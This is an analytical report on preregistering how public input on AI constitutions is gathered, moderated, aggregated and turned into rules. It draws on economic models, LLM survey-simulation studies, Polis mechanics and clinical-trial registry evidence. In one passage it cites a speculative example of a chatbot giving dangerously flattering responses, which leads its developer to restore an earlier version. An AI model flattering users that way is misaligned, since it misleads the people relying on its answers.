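Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, use a mathematical model to work out when a plan made in advance is worth having. An analyst, such as a drug company, reports to a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The sequence is as follows:

1. The decision-maker announces how reports will lead to a decision.
2. The analyst, who has some private expertise, may send a message before seeing any data. This is the pre-analysis plan.
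3. The analyst sees the available results and chooses which ones to report.
4. The decision-maker sees the message and the reported results, and decides.

The analyst can hide results but not falsify them. Hiding works because the decision-maker can't tell whether a missing result was hidden or the experiment never took place. Kasy and Spiess call this "plausible deniability".

In one example, an analyst has up to ten estimates of an effect that is really zero, each available with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If the decision-maker takes the reported estimates at face value, the analyst can get a false positive almost half the time, instead of the intended 5%. A suspicious decision-maker could insist on seeing all ten, but some are usually missing for innocent reasons, so real effects would hardly ever be recognized. A plan solves this by having the analyst state in advance which estimates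 will be available. The decision-maker then insists on exactly those and assumes the worst about any that are missing.

Kasy and Spiess prove that the early message is useful only if the analyst both has private information and wants something different from what the decision-maker wants. If their interests are the same, the analyst can explain everything afterwards and the decision-maker can believe it. If their interests differ and there is no early message, the decision-maker cannot use the analyst's expertise, because they cannot tell expert advice from self-serving advice.

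In a public-input process, the organizer is the analyst, and the decision-maker is anyone deciding whether to accept the text as the public's view. The organizer knows which pipelines staff tried. A developer may prefer principles that are easy for it to follow, and an outside institute probably wants the process to look like a success. Under the model, commitment is better in these cases. A developer that privately surveys its users to find out what annoys them has much less reason to commit, because it could mislead only itself. The model also suggests that readers should assume a registered robustness test failed if the organizer never reported it.

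The reasoning about hidden results applies to a collective choice with no true answer, but the false positive rates don't. The model leaves out the effort of writing a plan, the organizer's reputation, and reviewers who can ask for more results, any of which could make committing to a plan less worthwhile.

### Predicting the public before asking it

Registering a design before seeing the input protects the result only if the organizer doesn't yet know which design will favor which outcome. An organizer who can predict opinion could choose a favorable design first and then register it. Pilots and ordinary polls have always made some prediction possible, and simulated participants, language models that answer as if they were particular people, make it easy. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes such simulations as a way to anticipate how a discussion will go before involving real people.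 This is a sensible way to find confusing questions, but an organizer could also use it to find questions that favor the outcome they want.

How well this works depends on what the organizer wants to predict. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 experimental effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. This should worry anyone concerned about steering, because an organizer choosing between two wordings only needs to know which one will raise agreement.

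Simulations are much worse at predicting what people think in the first place. Jang and colleagues compared simulated Koreans with national surveys on eight questions about the environment and low birth rates. The six language models' average errors ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points. With the most detailed profiles, the main model picked the majority side on only five of the eight questions. No model got the direction of demographic differences right in more than half of the comparisons. The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

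American results are similar. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that they tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Such errors would make group-aware consensus hard to forecast, because it depends on agreement within each group.

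An organizer also has to decide how to run the simulation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated a published simulation study with 66 configurations. The correlation between the patterns in the simulated answers and those in the human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Without human data to check against, the organizer would not know which configuration to trust.

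Even a mediocre forecast gives the organizer some influence, though. In the earlier example, each of ten independent pipelines has a 20% chance of producing the preferred result. If a forecast correctly classifies each pipeline as favorable or unfavorable 70% of the time, an organizer who registers one classified as favorable gets the preferred result about 37% of the time. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, this rises to about 69%. Both figures are well above 20% but below the 89% chance for an organizer who waits for the votes and tries all ten pipelines. Preregistration therefore still reduces the organizer's influence, but by less as forecasts improve.

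The best available reply is for organizers to report their simulations, just as Vaccaro's proposed registration template asks researchers to report their pilots. Vaccaro concedes that people can lie about their pilots, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier. Publishing the design early also lets critics run their own simulations and object before the vote.

### Would open data be enough?

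Instead of committing to a pipeline, an organizer could publish everything afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did with the data and code for the public constitution. Anyone who doubts the cutoff can then try another. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) similarly recommends that organizers log the prompts, model, inputs and outputs when a language model combines proposals from different groups. This would let affected groups check whether the method suppresses disagreement or favors certain contributors.

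*The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) makes the standard scientific argument that even a full list of the analyses someone ran is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on other data. That argument has less force for public input. If the concern is hidden influence, outsiders can learn a great deal by applying other pipelines to the same votes. Kasy and Spiess's model supports this, since a decision-maker who knows exactly what data exist can demand all of them.

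Open voting data covers only the options that people saw. If a moderator rejected a statement before anyone voted on it, no later analysis can recover the votes it would have received. It also leaves the checking to outsiders. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will systematically test alternatives, and any who do may finish only after the developer has trained the model.

Critics can also choose their analysis after seeing the data. If ten defensible pipelines give an organizer an 89% chance of finding a result it likes, they give the same chance to a lobby group that wants to discredit the process. With open data but no registered plan, an honest organizer has no good way to show that the published text deserves more weight than the lobby's version. A registered plan provides one, because the organizer chose it before either side knew the votes. The data still need to be open so that others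 can check that the organizer followed the plan.

### Good records of bad designs

An organizer can follow a registered pipeline exactly and still produce a bad result. The seed statements might all make the developer look good, or the aggregation rule might exclude every contested question. Registration puts such flaws on record before the vote, when they are still easy to fix, but that helps only if someone reads the plan and the organizer listens to their objections.

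Other flaws become visible only once the input arrives. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models a researcher who registers the method that looks best beforehand, learns from the data that another would be better, and reports both results. Gelman and Loken criticize data-dependent choices, but they say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own research, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. They recommend it mainly where researchers can easily collect new data, so that an open-ended first study can lead to a second one with a fixed plan. To follow that approach, an organizer would have to pay for a second round of public input.

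Any single pipeline is also somewhat arbitrary, however early the organizer picks it. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of pipelines and a rule for combining their results. For example, an organizer might promise to adopt only those principles that pass in at least eight of ten registered pipelines. This makes it harder to get a favorable text by chance or on purpose, provided that the pipelines differ enough. Ten pipelines that vary only the voting formula would probably produce similar results whatever the public said.

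## What would a registration have to specify?

A useful plan is specific enough that a stranger with the raw data could either reproduce the final text or find the step where staff departed from the plan. A promise to "remove duplicates and keep the principles with broad support" constrains the organizer little, because almost any text could fit that description.

A precise registration lets readers see how a later change to the analysis affected the result. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of how often language models leave out clinical information, includes a table comparing each registered test with the one that was run. For the first hypothesis, the plan was to average scores by scenario and exclude empty responses. The final analysis instead used individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score of 4. Because the plan had specified how to treat empty responses, the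 table could also give the result under the original plan, in which five of the six models pass and GPT-5.2 narrowly fails (p = 0.08).

### What existing templates supply

Vaccaro has written a registration template for experiments in which language models replace human participants. Researchers give the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4"), the settings that control randomness, and the limits on length and retries. They also give every prompt in full instead of paraphrasing it, because small changes in wording or even formatting can alter what a model does. Researchers who reach the model through a company's servers also record the date, since the company may change the model without changing its name.

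The template also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried in pilot runs, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. In Vaccaro's view, trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the registered prompt may have been the one that gave the expected answer. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across models or prompts must list all the variants beforehand and report every result. Researchers also confirm that they have not yet started collecting data.

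Vaccaro replies to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes it more necessary, since researchers can keep running variants until one works. In a public-input process, recruiting a thousand people costs enough that few organizers would do it twice to get a better result, but asking a language model for new options, or for another way to merge statements, costs almost nothing. Vaccaro's fields are most useful for these cheap steps. They do not cover how to moderate people's contributions, combine their votes or turn the result into rules.

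*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems in six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analyzing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase and complete the record at the end of the sixth, explaining any deviations from the plan.

An organizer could borrow the protocol's opening step, in which evaluators state the project's purpose and what would count as success before they choose a method. The Anthropic team set its cutoff partly so that it could compare two trained models. That reason is sensible for research but weaker if the purpose is to find out what the public wants, so readers need to know the purpose to judge the cutoff. The closing report would also be useful, because when Carro and colleagues applied their protocol to existing studies,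 they often found too little published information to fill it in.

Other parts of the protocol fit public-input processes less well. The protocol schedules pilot tests after registration and lets evaluators adjust the plan in response, as long as they document the changes. But a pilot would show the organizer what some of the public thinks, so it is safer to run the pilot before registration and publish its votes with the plan. The protocol also allows private registration, which may suit a company that wants to keep a safety test secret but would prevent participants and critics from seeing the plan and objecting to it.

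Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is less suitable for research that involves AI but isn't mainly about it. The protocol also doesn't cover how to turn results into decisions, because that depends on the context. A 1% error rate, for example, might be acceptable in an image classifier but catastrophic in a self-driving car. Both limits apply to a public-input process, because it measures people's views and its result is supposed to guide a decision.

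A "preregistered" plan does not always have an independent record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the word to mean that the researchers wrote their predictions to a file in their own project repository and recorded the time and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper discloses that these are local records. With such a system, an organizer with a stake in the result could prepare several plans, each with its own hash, and later show only the one that fits. A public registry makes this harder because anyone can see how many plans the organizer filed.

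### From vague entries to checkable ones

The table gives invented entries for a process similar to Anthropic's. It lists rewording as a separate commitment because an organizer could easily specify everything up to the vote count and forget that someone still has to write the rules.

| Commitment | Vague entry | Entry precise enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Option generator | "A language model will write a range of responses." | "The attached model version, prompts and settings. Four responses per question, taking the first four it writes. Replace a response only if it exceeds 200 words. Publish all drafts." |
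| Curation | "Moderators will remove duplicates and irrelevant statements." | "Two moderators, who cannot see votes, apply the attached grounds and examples. A third settles disagreements. A public log lists every decision." |
| Aggregation | "We will keep statements with support across groups." | "Group-aware consensus with two groups, calculated by the attached script from all votes cast before closing. Passes count as votes. Keep scores of 0.70 or more, without rounding." |
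| Rewording | "We will lightly edit statements for training." | "Put each statement in the form 'Choose the response that...', change only the grammar, and publish both versions side by side." |
| Robustness | "We will check that the results are robust." | "Run the 12 attached pipelines and publish all the results. Keep a principle only if it passes in at least 10." |

### Who or what writes the options

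An organizer can attach options written by people to the plan. If a language model writes the options, the same prompt can produce a different response each time, so the number of drafts matters as much as the prompt. Suppose one response in ten frames an issue the way staff would like. If the model writes four responses and staff use all of them, the chance that at least one has that framing is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If the model writes 40 and staff choose four, they can include one with that framing 98.5% of the time. In either case, the organizer could truthfully report that a model wrote the four options from the published prompt.

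A registration can prevent staff from choosing drafts by taste if it specifies a rule for discarding them that outsiders can apply themselves. In the experiments in *Generative Social Choice* (2025), several methods propose candidate statements, and the algorithm returns only the one with the most predicted supporters. GPT-4o makes those predictions, so an organizer who used this rule would also have to register the model and its prompts.

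If a model interviews participants, its instructions belong in the plan too. Anthis and colleagues print their interviewer's instructions word for word, including a ban on asking people for specific percentages. The ban could matter because agents in their simulations had more influence when they stated preferences in numbers.

Even a complete entry may not let anyone reproduce the options later, because companies retire their models. To address this, an organizer can file the plan, generate the options, and then publish every draft before inviting participants. Critics could then apply the discard rule to the drafts without access to the model.

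### Which contributions survive

Huang and colleagues rejected statements on reasonable grounds, but two careful people could apply those grounds differently, so a registration should include borderline examples. Their moderators also reworded statements where they could instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users." That change is harmless, but rewording can begin before the vote, so the registration should say when a moderator may do it.

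Whether moderators can see votes before ruling on a statement depends partly on the software. Polis's permissive setting shows new statements immediately, so a moderator can wait to see how people vote on a statement before removing it. An organizer who wants to prevent this should register the strict setting, which requires approval before a statement appears. The registration should also set a deadline for approval decisions, so that statements don't wait in the queue until most participants have left.

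The plan also has to cover statements that moderators never judge. In the conversations for which Gelauff reports moderation outcomes, about a sixth of participants' statements were neither approved nor rejected. Under the strict setting, Polis never shows such statements, so a tired moderator can exclude a statement by not reviewing it.

A rule for merging duplicates needs as much detail. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles from people's stated reasons and values, comes close. It sorts similar principles into clusters, then uses a version of GPT-4.1 identified by date to summarize the five closest to the center of each cluster. When two clusters express the same idea, it keeps the one with the lower score on a stated measure of spread. The paper says that the choice of embedding model, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them, is not critical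 as long as performance is comparable. Even if that is true, leaving the model unspecified would let an organizer try several and choose among the results.

If statements are merged after the vote, the plan must also say which votes count toward the merged statement. Suppose 80% of voters agree that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, and 65% agree that it should be adaptable and flexible for them. Nobody has voted on the combined sentence, and its support could be below 65% if some people like only one half. A cautious rule would give it the lower of the two scores. Keeping the wording of whichever original received more votes would avoid the problem but lose detail.

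Finally, the organizer needs a log of refused submissions that records when and why each was refused and, if a moderator posted a replacement, links the two versions. Polis's exports lack these details, and participants aren't told what happened to their submissions, so the organizer would have to keep the log separately. The organizer could withhold abusive text and personal details but still count those entries.

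### How votes become a result

The formula for group-aware consensus multiplies estimated rates of agreement, which can be calculated in several ways. Suppose that in each of two opinion groups, 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass. If passes count as votes, each group's rate is 60% and the statement's score is 0.36. If they don't, each rate is 75% and the score is 0.56. A cutoff of 0.5 would exclude the statement in the first case and admit it in the second.

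Missing votes cause a similar problem, since most people in a large conversation never see most statements. If only three people in a group voted on a statement and all agreed, the raw agreement rate is 100%. Polis's routing formula smooths such rates by adding one agreement and two votes, which would give 80%. With two groups like this, the score is 1 without smoothing and 0.64 with it. The organizer should state whether rates will be smoothed and how many votes a statement needs before it can qualify.

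A registration would also have to specify whose votes count. Polis normally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, unless they have voted on every available statement. It also assumes that people agree with the statements they submit. Gelauff used their other votes to test this and predicted that they would disagree with 18.5% of the statements for which a prediction was possible. In the Anthropic project, the published chart of the two opinion groups shows 708 and 386 participants, a total of 1,094, although the sample had 1,002. The chart may include people the team later removed as invalid, but a reader would have to guess which votes produced the groups.

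Registering "Polis's standard method" would not determine how voters are grouped. Because the software builds each grouping on the one before it, Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes. An organizer can avoid this by attaching a script that sorts voters once, from the final votes. The plan could fix the number of groups or give a rule for finding it, such as choosing the number from two to five that best separates the groups, with ties going to the smaller number. The lower limit matters too, because Polis always looks for at least two groups and so will divide even a public that has no real factions.

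A trial run on made-up votes would catch mistakes in the script before they could affect anyone. Polis's database, for example, stores "agree" as −1 and "disagree" as +1, but its export reverses the signs. A script written for one and used on the other would rank the statements in reverse order. An organizer who found such an error after the vote would have to fix it, but might face suspicion for changing the analysis.

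A registration that sets a cutoff would also need to specify how to handle ties. If the plan is to admit 40 statements and the 40th and 41st have equal scores, staff could admit both, neither, or the one they prefer. Registering a rule to admit all tied statements would remove that choice.

### How the result becomes a rule

A registration could specify the exact format of each principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to write principles of at most 20 words that all start with "Select the response that". Anyone can check both requirements, but neither ensures that a principle keeps its meaning. A 20-word limit could force a writer to drop the exception that made a statement acceptable to both sides.

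In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a language model one fixed prompt to put 185 statements from various sources into a standard form and another to turn them into training principles. They checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no correction. Most of this work can therefore follow a registered prompt, but about one principle in nine needed a human editor, and the plan should specify what that editor may change.

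Their study also suggests that a principle's wording can affect how a model applies it. They had a language model use each principle to choose between pairs of responses, then compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 27% higher for positively worded principles, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable". With an average match rate of 58%, that is roughly six percentage points. The comparison is mostly between different principles rather than two wordings of the same one, so subject matter may explain part of the gap. Kyrychenko and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern after training, when models followed specific, negatively worded principles best. An organizer who is free to change "should not" to "should" after the vote may therefore be choosing how strongly a principle affects the model.

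For a document like Anthropic's current constitution, where a fixed template is no use, the organizer could promise to publish a list that matches each new passage to the statements behind it and shows which winning statements led to no passage. Outsiders would still have to judge whether a passage is faithful, but they would know what to compare it with. The organizer could also ask a random sample of participants whether the new wording means what they voted for, and register the share who must say yes.

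### Which other pipelines to run

Registering a set of pipelines, as Vaccaro suggests, means planning a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of design choices and report all the results. The plan also needs a rule for summarizing the results. Researchers could plot them from lowest to highest (a specification curve) or combine them in a statistical model that allows for their similarities (hierarchical pooling). They could also use the worst case, which for a public-input process would mean giving each statement its lowest score from any pipeline.

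Three ways of grouping voters, two ways of treating passes and two formulas make 12 pipelines, and a computer can run them all in minutes because they use the same votes. Changing the options is harder because people have to judge the new ones. The organizer could randomly assign half the participants to options from a second language model. With 1,000 participants, this would raise the margin of error for a 50% agreement rate from about 3.1 percentage points to about 4.4, because only 500 people would judge each set of options. That loss of precision seems worth accepting for most processes, given the evidence that the option writer matters more than the voting formula.

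Besides listing the pipelines, the organizer has to define what counts as the same result. Suppose two pipelines each produce 20 principles and have 16 in common. They agree on 80% of each list, but on only 67% of the 24 different principles in the two lists combined. An organizer with a 75% threshold could therefore decide whether the test passes by choosing the measure afterwards. Counting how many pipelines include each principle is usually more informative.

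The last part of the entry covers what happens if the pipelines disagree. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on record. An organizer could adapt these labels by calling a principle settled if it passes in nearly every pipeline, contested if the public is divided whichever pipeline is used, and underdetermined if the answer depends on the pipeline. A developer can learn about the public from contested principles, but underdetermined ones mainly reflect the method, so presenting them as public demands would be misleading.

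Some researchers have committed themselves to consequences like this. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a language model tuned for the subject of longevity, includes a registration under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". The researchers did deviate, so they gave no verdict on that study's hypotheses. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to public complaints about deployed AI systems. Their design pairs the pattern of reports that should trigger action with the action to take. In one speculative example, widespread reports of dangerous flattery from a chatbot lead its developer to restore an earlier version. Without such a pairing, an organizer could run all 12 pipelines, publish the disagreement in an appendix and recommend the text it already preferred.

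### A hypothetical registration

Suppose an institute wants to know how an AI assistant should respond when a user asks for its opinion on a contested political issue. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a preregistered test of existing assistants, treats abortion and Catalan independence as contested, climate change as supported by ample scientific evidence, and Nazism as morally settled. People may want different behavior in each case, so the institute has to name the issues in advance. The test also counts refusal as an outcome. The public may want the assistant to refuse, so a rule that discards refusals as failed responses would remove one of the main options.

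In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray at UC Berkeley, participants rate responses to political questions and give their own position on the topic. This lets the researchers compare approval across perspectives without using software to find opinion groups.

The following registration is hypothetical, and so are its attachments:

- Purpose: recommend one rule to the developer for questions about abortion, gun control, immigration levels and the death penalty.
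- Participants: 1,200 US adults from a named survey panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and party. A random 200 propose options, and the other 1,000 vote.
- Option generator: staff describe four approaches in a sentence each. The assistant could decline, decline but explain the main positions, give an opinion with the best case against it, or give an opinion only if the user asks again. The attached model version writes one response per approach and issue from the attached prompts, at the attached settings. Staff replace only responses over 150 words, with the next draft under the limit, and publish every draft before voting.
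- Curation: each of the 200 may propose another approach. Two moderators admit it if it differs in substance from those already listed and an assistant could carry it out. A third settles disagreements. If they admit more than two, a public lottery picks two, and the same model writes the responses. Moderation ends before voting begins, and a log gives the reason for every refusal.
- Voting: each person states a position on two randomly chosen issues, then marks every approach to those issues "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "unsure".
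- Aggregation: on each issue, an approach scores the lower of the two sides' acceptance rates, and its final score is the average over the four issues. "Unsure" counts as not accepting. Blank answers, and people who take neither side, do not count. The highest score wins if it is at least 0.5 and leads by more than 0.01.
- Rewording: the rule is "When a user asks for your opinion on a contested political issue," followed by the winning description, unchanged.
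- Robustness: run all eight combinations of three choices. The score uses the lower rate or the average of the two, "unsure" counts as not accepting or drops out, and the groups are the two sides of the issue or the two main parties. Recommend an approach only if it wins in at least seven. Otherwise, publish all eight results and recommend nothing.
- Pilot: 40 people and nine versions of the prompt, with all responses and ratings attached.
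- Record: a public registry, with no embargo, before the first invitation. After any deviation that could change the winner, the result is descriptive only.

Now suppose that explaining the main positions and giving an opinion with the best case against it are the two leading approaches, with the same invented ratings on every issue:

| Approach | Side 1: acceptable / unsure / unacceptable | Side 2: acceptable / unsure / unacceptable | Score if "unsure" counts | Score if "unsure" drops out |
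|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the positions | 58% / 30% / 12% | 56% / 30% / 14% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Give an opinion and the case against it | 66% / 4% / 30% | 62% / 4% / 34% | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Giving an opinion wins if "unsure" answers count as not accepting, and explaining the positions wins if they are excluded. Averaging the two sides doesn't change either result. If grouping by party doesn't change them either, each approach wins in four of the eight pipelines, and the institute can't recommend one over the other. Without the registration, staff could have argued convincingly for whichever treatment of "unsure" gave the answer they preferred. The disagreement also makes it worth asking the public whether an assistant should favor the approach that more people accept or the one that fewer people object to.

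The plan has several weaknesses. Staff chose the four starting approaches, and the main score ignores people who take neither side of an issue, even though they may have the strongest views about an assistant that takes one. The 0.01 margin is also arbitrary. The institute could base it on how consistently people answer. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes one way to measure this, in which participants choose between responses in ten scenarios and later see the same ten in a different order.

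### Has anyone registered a process like this?

Four searches of a large preprint server found no public-input process on AI whose organizer had registered its own design choices. The searches did not cover the registries themselves or the wider web, so they could have missed a plan that never led to a paper.

The closest examples are registered studies of opinions or of AI systems. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) registered its hypotheses and analysis in April 2025 and later listed each change and its date. It used a larger statistical model than planned and argues that this made its conclusions more cautious. An organizer could keep the same kind of record. The searches found no organizer who has tried this, so the best evidence on whether registration restrains people comes from medicine and the social sciences.

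## Have registries stopped selective reporting in medicine and the social sciences?

Trial registries have made selective reporting much easier to detect, but they have not stopped it. Medicine has the longest record because sponsors have had to register many clinical trials for about twenty years. Economists and psychologists started later and mostly register by choice. In all three fields, people have generally completed the steps that someone checks, such as obtaining a registration number, and have been less reliable about the other steps.

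### How registration became compulsory

In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, for example, the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes named in the protocol. As Melanie Newman reported in the *BMJ* in 2010, it looked effective only on four new measures that the researchers introduced after an initial analysis. It showed no benefit on another 15 new measures. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of a false positive on each of 19 independent measures, it will look effective on at least one of them 62% of the time, though correlation between the measures lowers that figure.

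This practice is called outcome switching. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) defines it as dropping a registered primary outcome (the main result a trial sets out to measure), adding an unregistered one, swapping primary and secondary outcomes, or changing when an outcome is measured. An organizer who replaces the aggregation rule after a public vote does much the same thing.

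A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. The law covered only trials for serious or life-threatening diseases and provided no means of enforcement. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for failing to reveal results suggesting that certain antidepressants might be harmful. Soon afterwards, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that from July 2005 its members would consider only registered trials, which gave researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal a strong reason to register.

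Congress broadened the duty in 2007. The law firm King & Spalding traces today's requirements to Section 801 of that year's Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act and to detailed rules issued in 2016. Sponsors must register covered trials and submit their results, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine those who don't. However, neither the editors' rule nor the law required anyone to compare each published paper with its registration.

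### Fewer positive heart trials

The most striking evidence that registration works comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) and each with direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the drop.

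Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to present that measure as their main finding, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, close to the earlier rate.

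Registration coincides exactly with the year 2000 in this sample, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations and say they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

| Other explanation | What Kaplan and Irvin report |
|---|---|
| Later trials tested drugs against effective treatments instead of placebos | Unlikely, since 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo |
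| Industry influence changed the results | Unlikely, since this should produce more positive results, and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support |
| Fewer effective new drugs were available | Unlikely, since researchers had already studied nearly all of the treatments |
| Routine heart care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Possible |
| The institute became more involved in designing and running trials | Possible, since investigators started most earlier trials, while the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of later ones |

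The trials' dates also cast doubt on whether registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, even if it had started years earlier. Their list shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, compared with one of the seven that began later. Most of the fall therefore occurred in trials that began before anyone could register them. Registration may still have committed their investigators to an outcome before they saw the results, but a change in how the institute chose or ran its trials during the 1990s would fit the dates equally well.

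The sample is also small, with two successes in 25 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The success rate for very large trials in general falls between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

Other before-and-after evidence is mixed. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys that found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance cutoffs when medical journals began requiring registration. It also cites Oostrom, who found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favor their sponsors.

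### Checking papers against their plans

A more direct test is to compare a published paper with its plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. They looked for a protocol from before the trial began and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. They searched the paper for each planned outcome and listed any outcomes that weren't in the plan. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. When they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

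| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

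Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. That figure probably overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter, and the project did not judge whether a change affected a trial's conclusions. Thirteen trials (19%) failed to report at least one planned primary outcome anywhere in the paper. Still, all five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that asks researchers to declare and explain changes to their outcomes.

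In reply to the COMPare team, editors at the *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a matter for the people running the registries. *The Lancet*'s editors left the trials' authors to reply, and the letters it published took an average of 150 days to appear. The editors of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* also said that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although papers in both journals had added several unplanned ones.

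Editors at *Annals* objected to the approach itself, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that planning in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that the guideline allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they disclose the change. The editors' complaint that registry entries can be vague or outdated was stronger. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. An organizer who files one plan with a registry and gives participants a different one would create the same problem.

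COMPare covered six weeks in 2015, but larger and newer reviews have found similar problems. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles that compared studies with their plans, almost all of them in medicine. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so the share of undisclosed changes must be lower by an unknown amount. The rates also varied so much between articles that a new article could reasonably report a rate anywhere from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes.

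Several reviews from 2026 suggest that the problem persists:

- In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, the primary outcomes differed from the registry in 8 of 45 trials and the secondary outcomes in 30 of 45. The comparison used the *last* version of each registry entry, so it missed any change that researchers had already made in the registry.
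- In *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, only 13 of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement had registered in advance. Four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the one they had registered.
- *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* looked at studies that follow a health measure over time, before and after a policy or treatment begins. In 31 of 42 studies, at least one outcome differed from the protocol, and researchers gave a reason for only 28% of the outcomes that differed.

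These reviews cover narrow specialties, and older trials may account for some of the poor results. The reviews do not show whether outcome switching is becoming more or less common.

### Results that never appear

Some researchers register a trial and then publish nothing. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of studies very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that even studies linked to newly approved drugs took longer on average to post results than the legal limit of one year.

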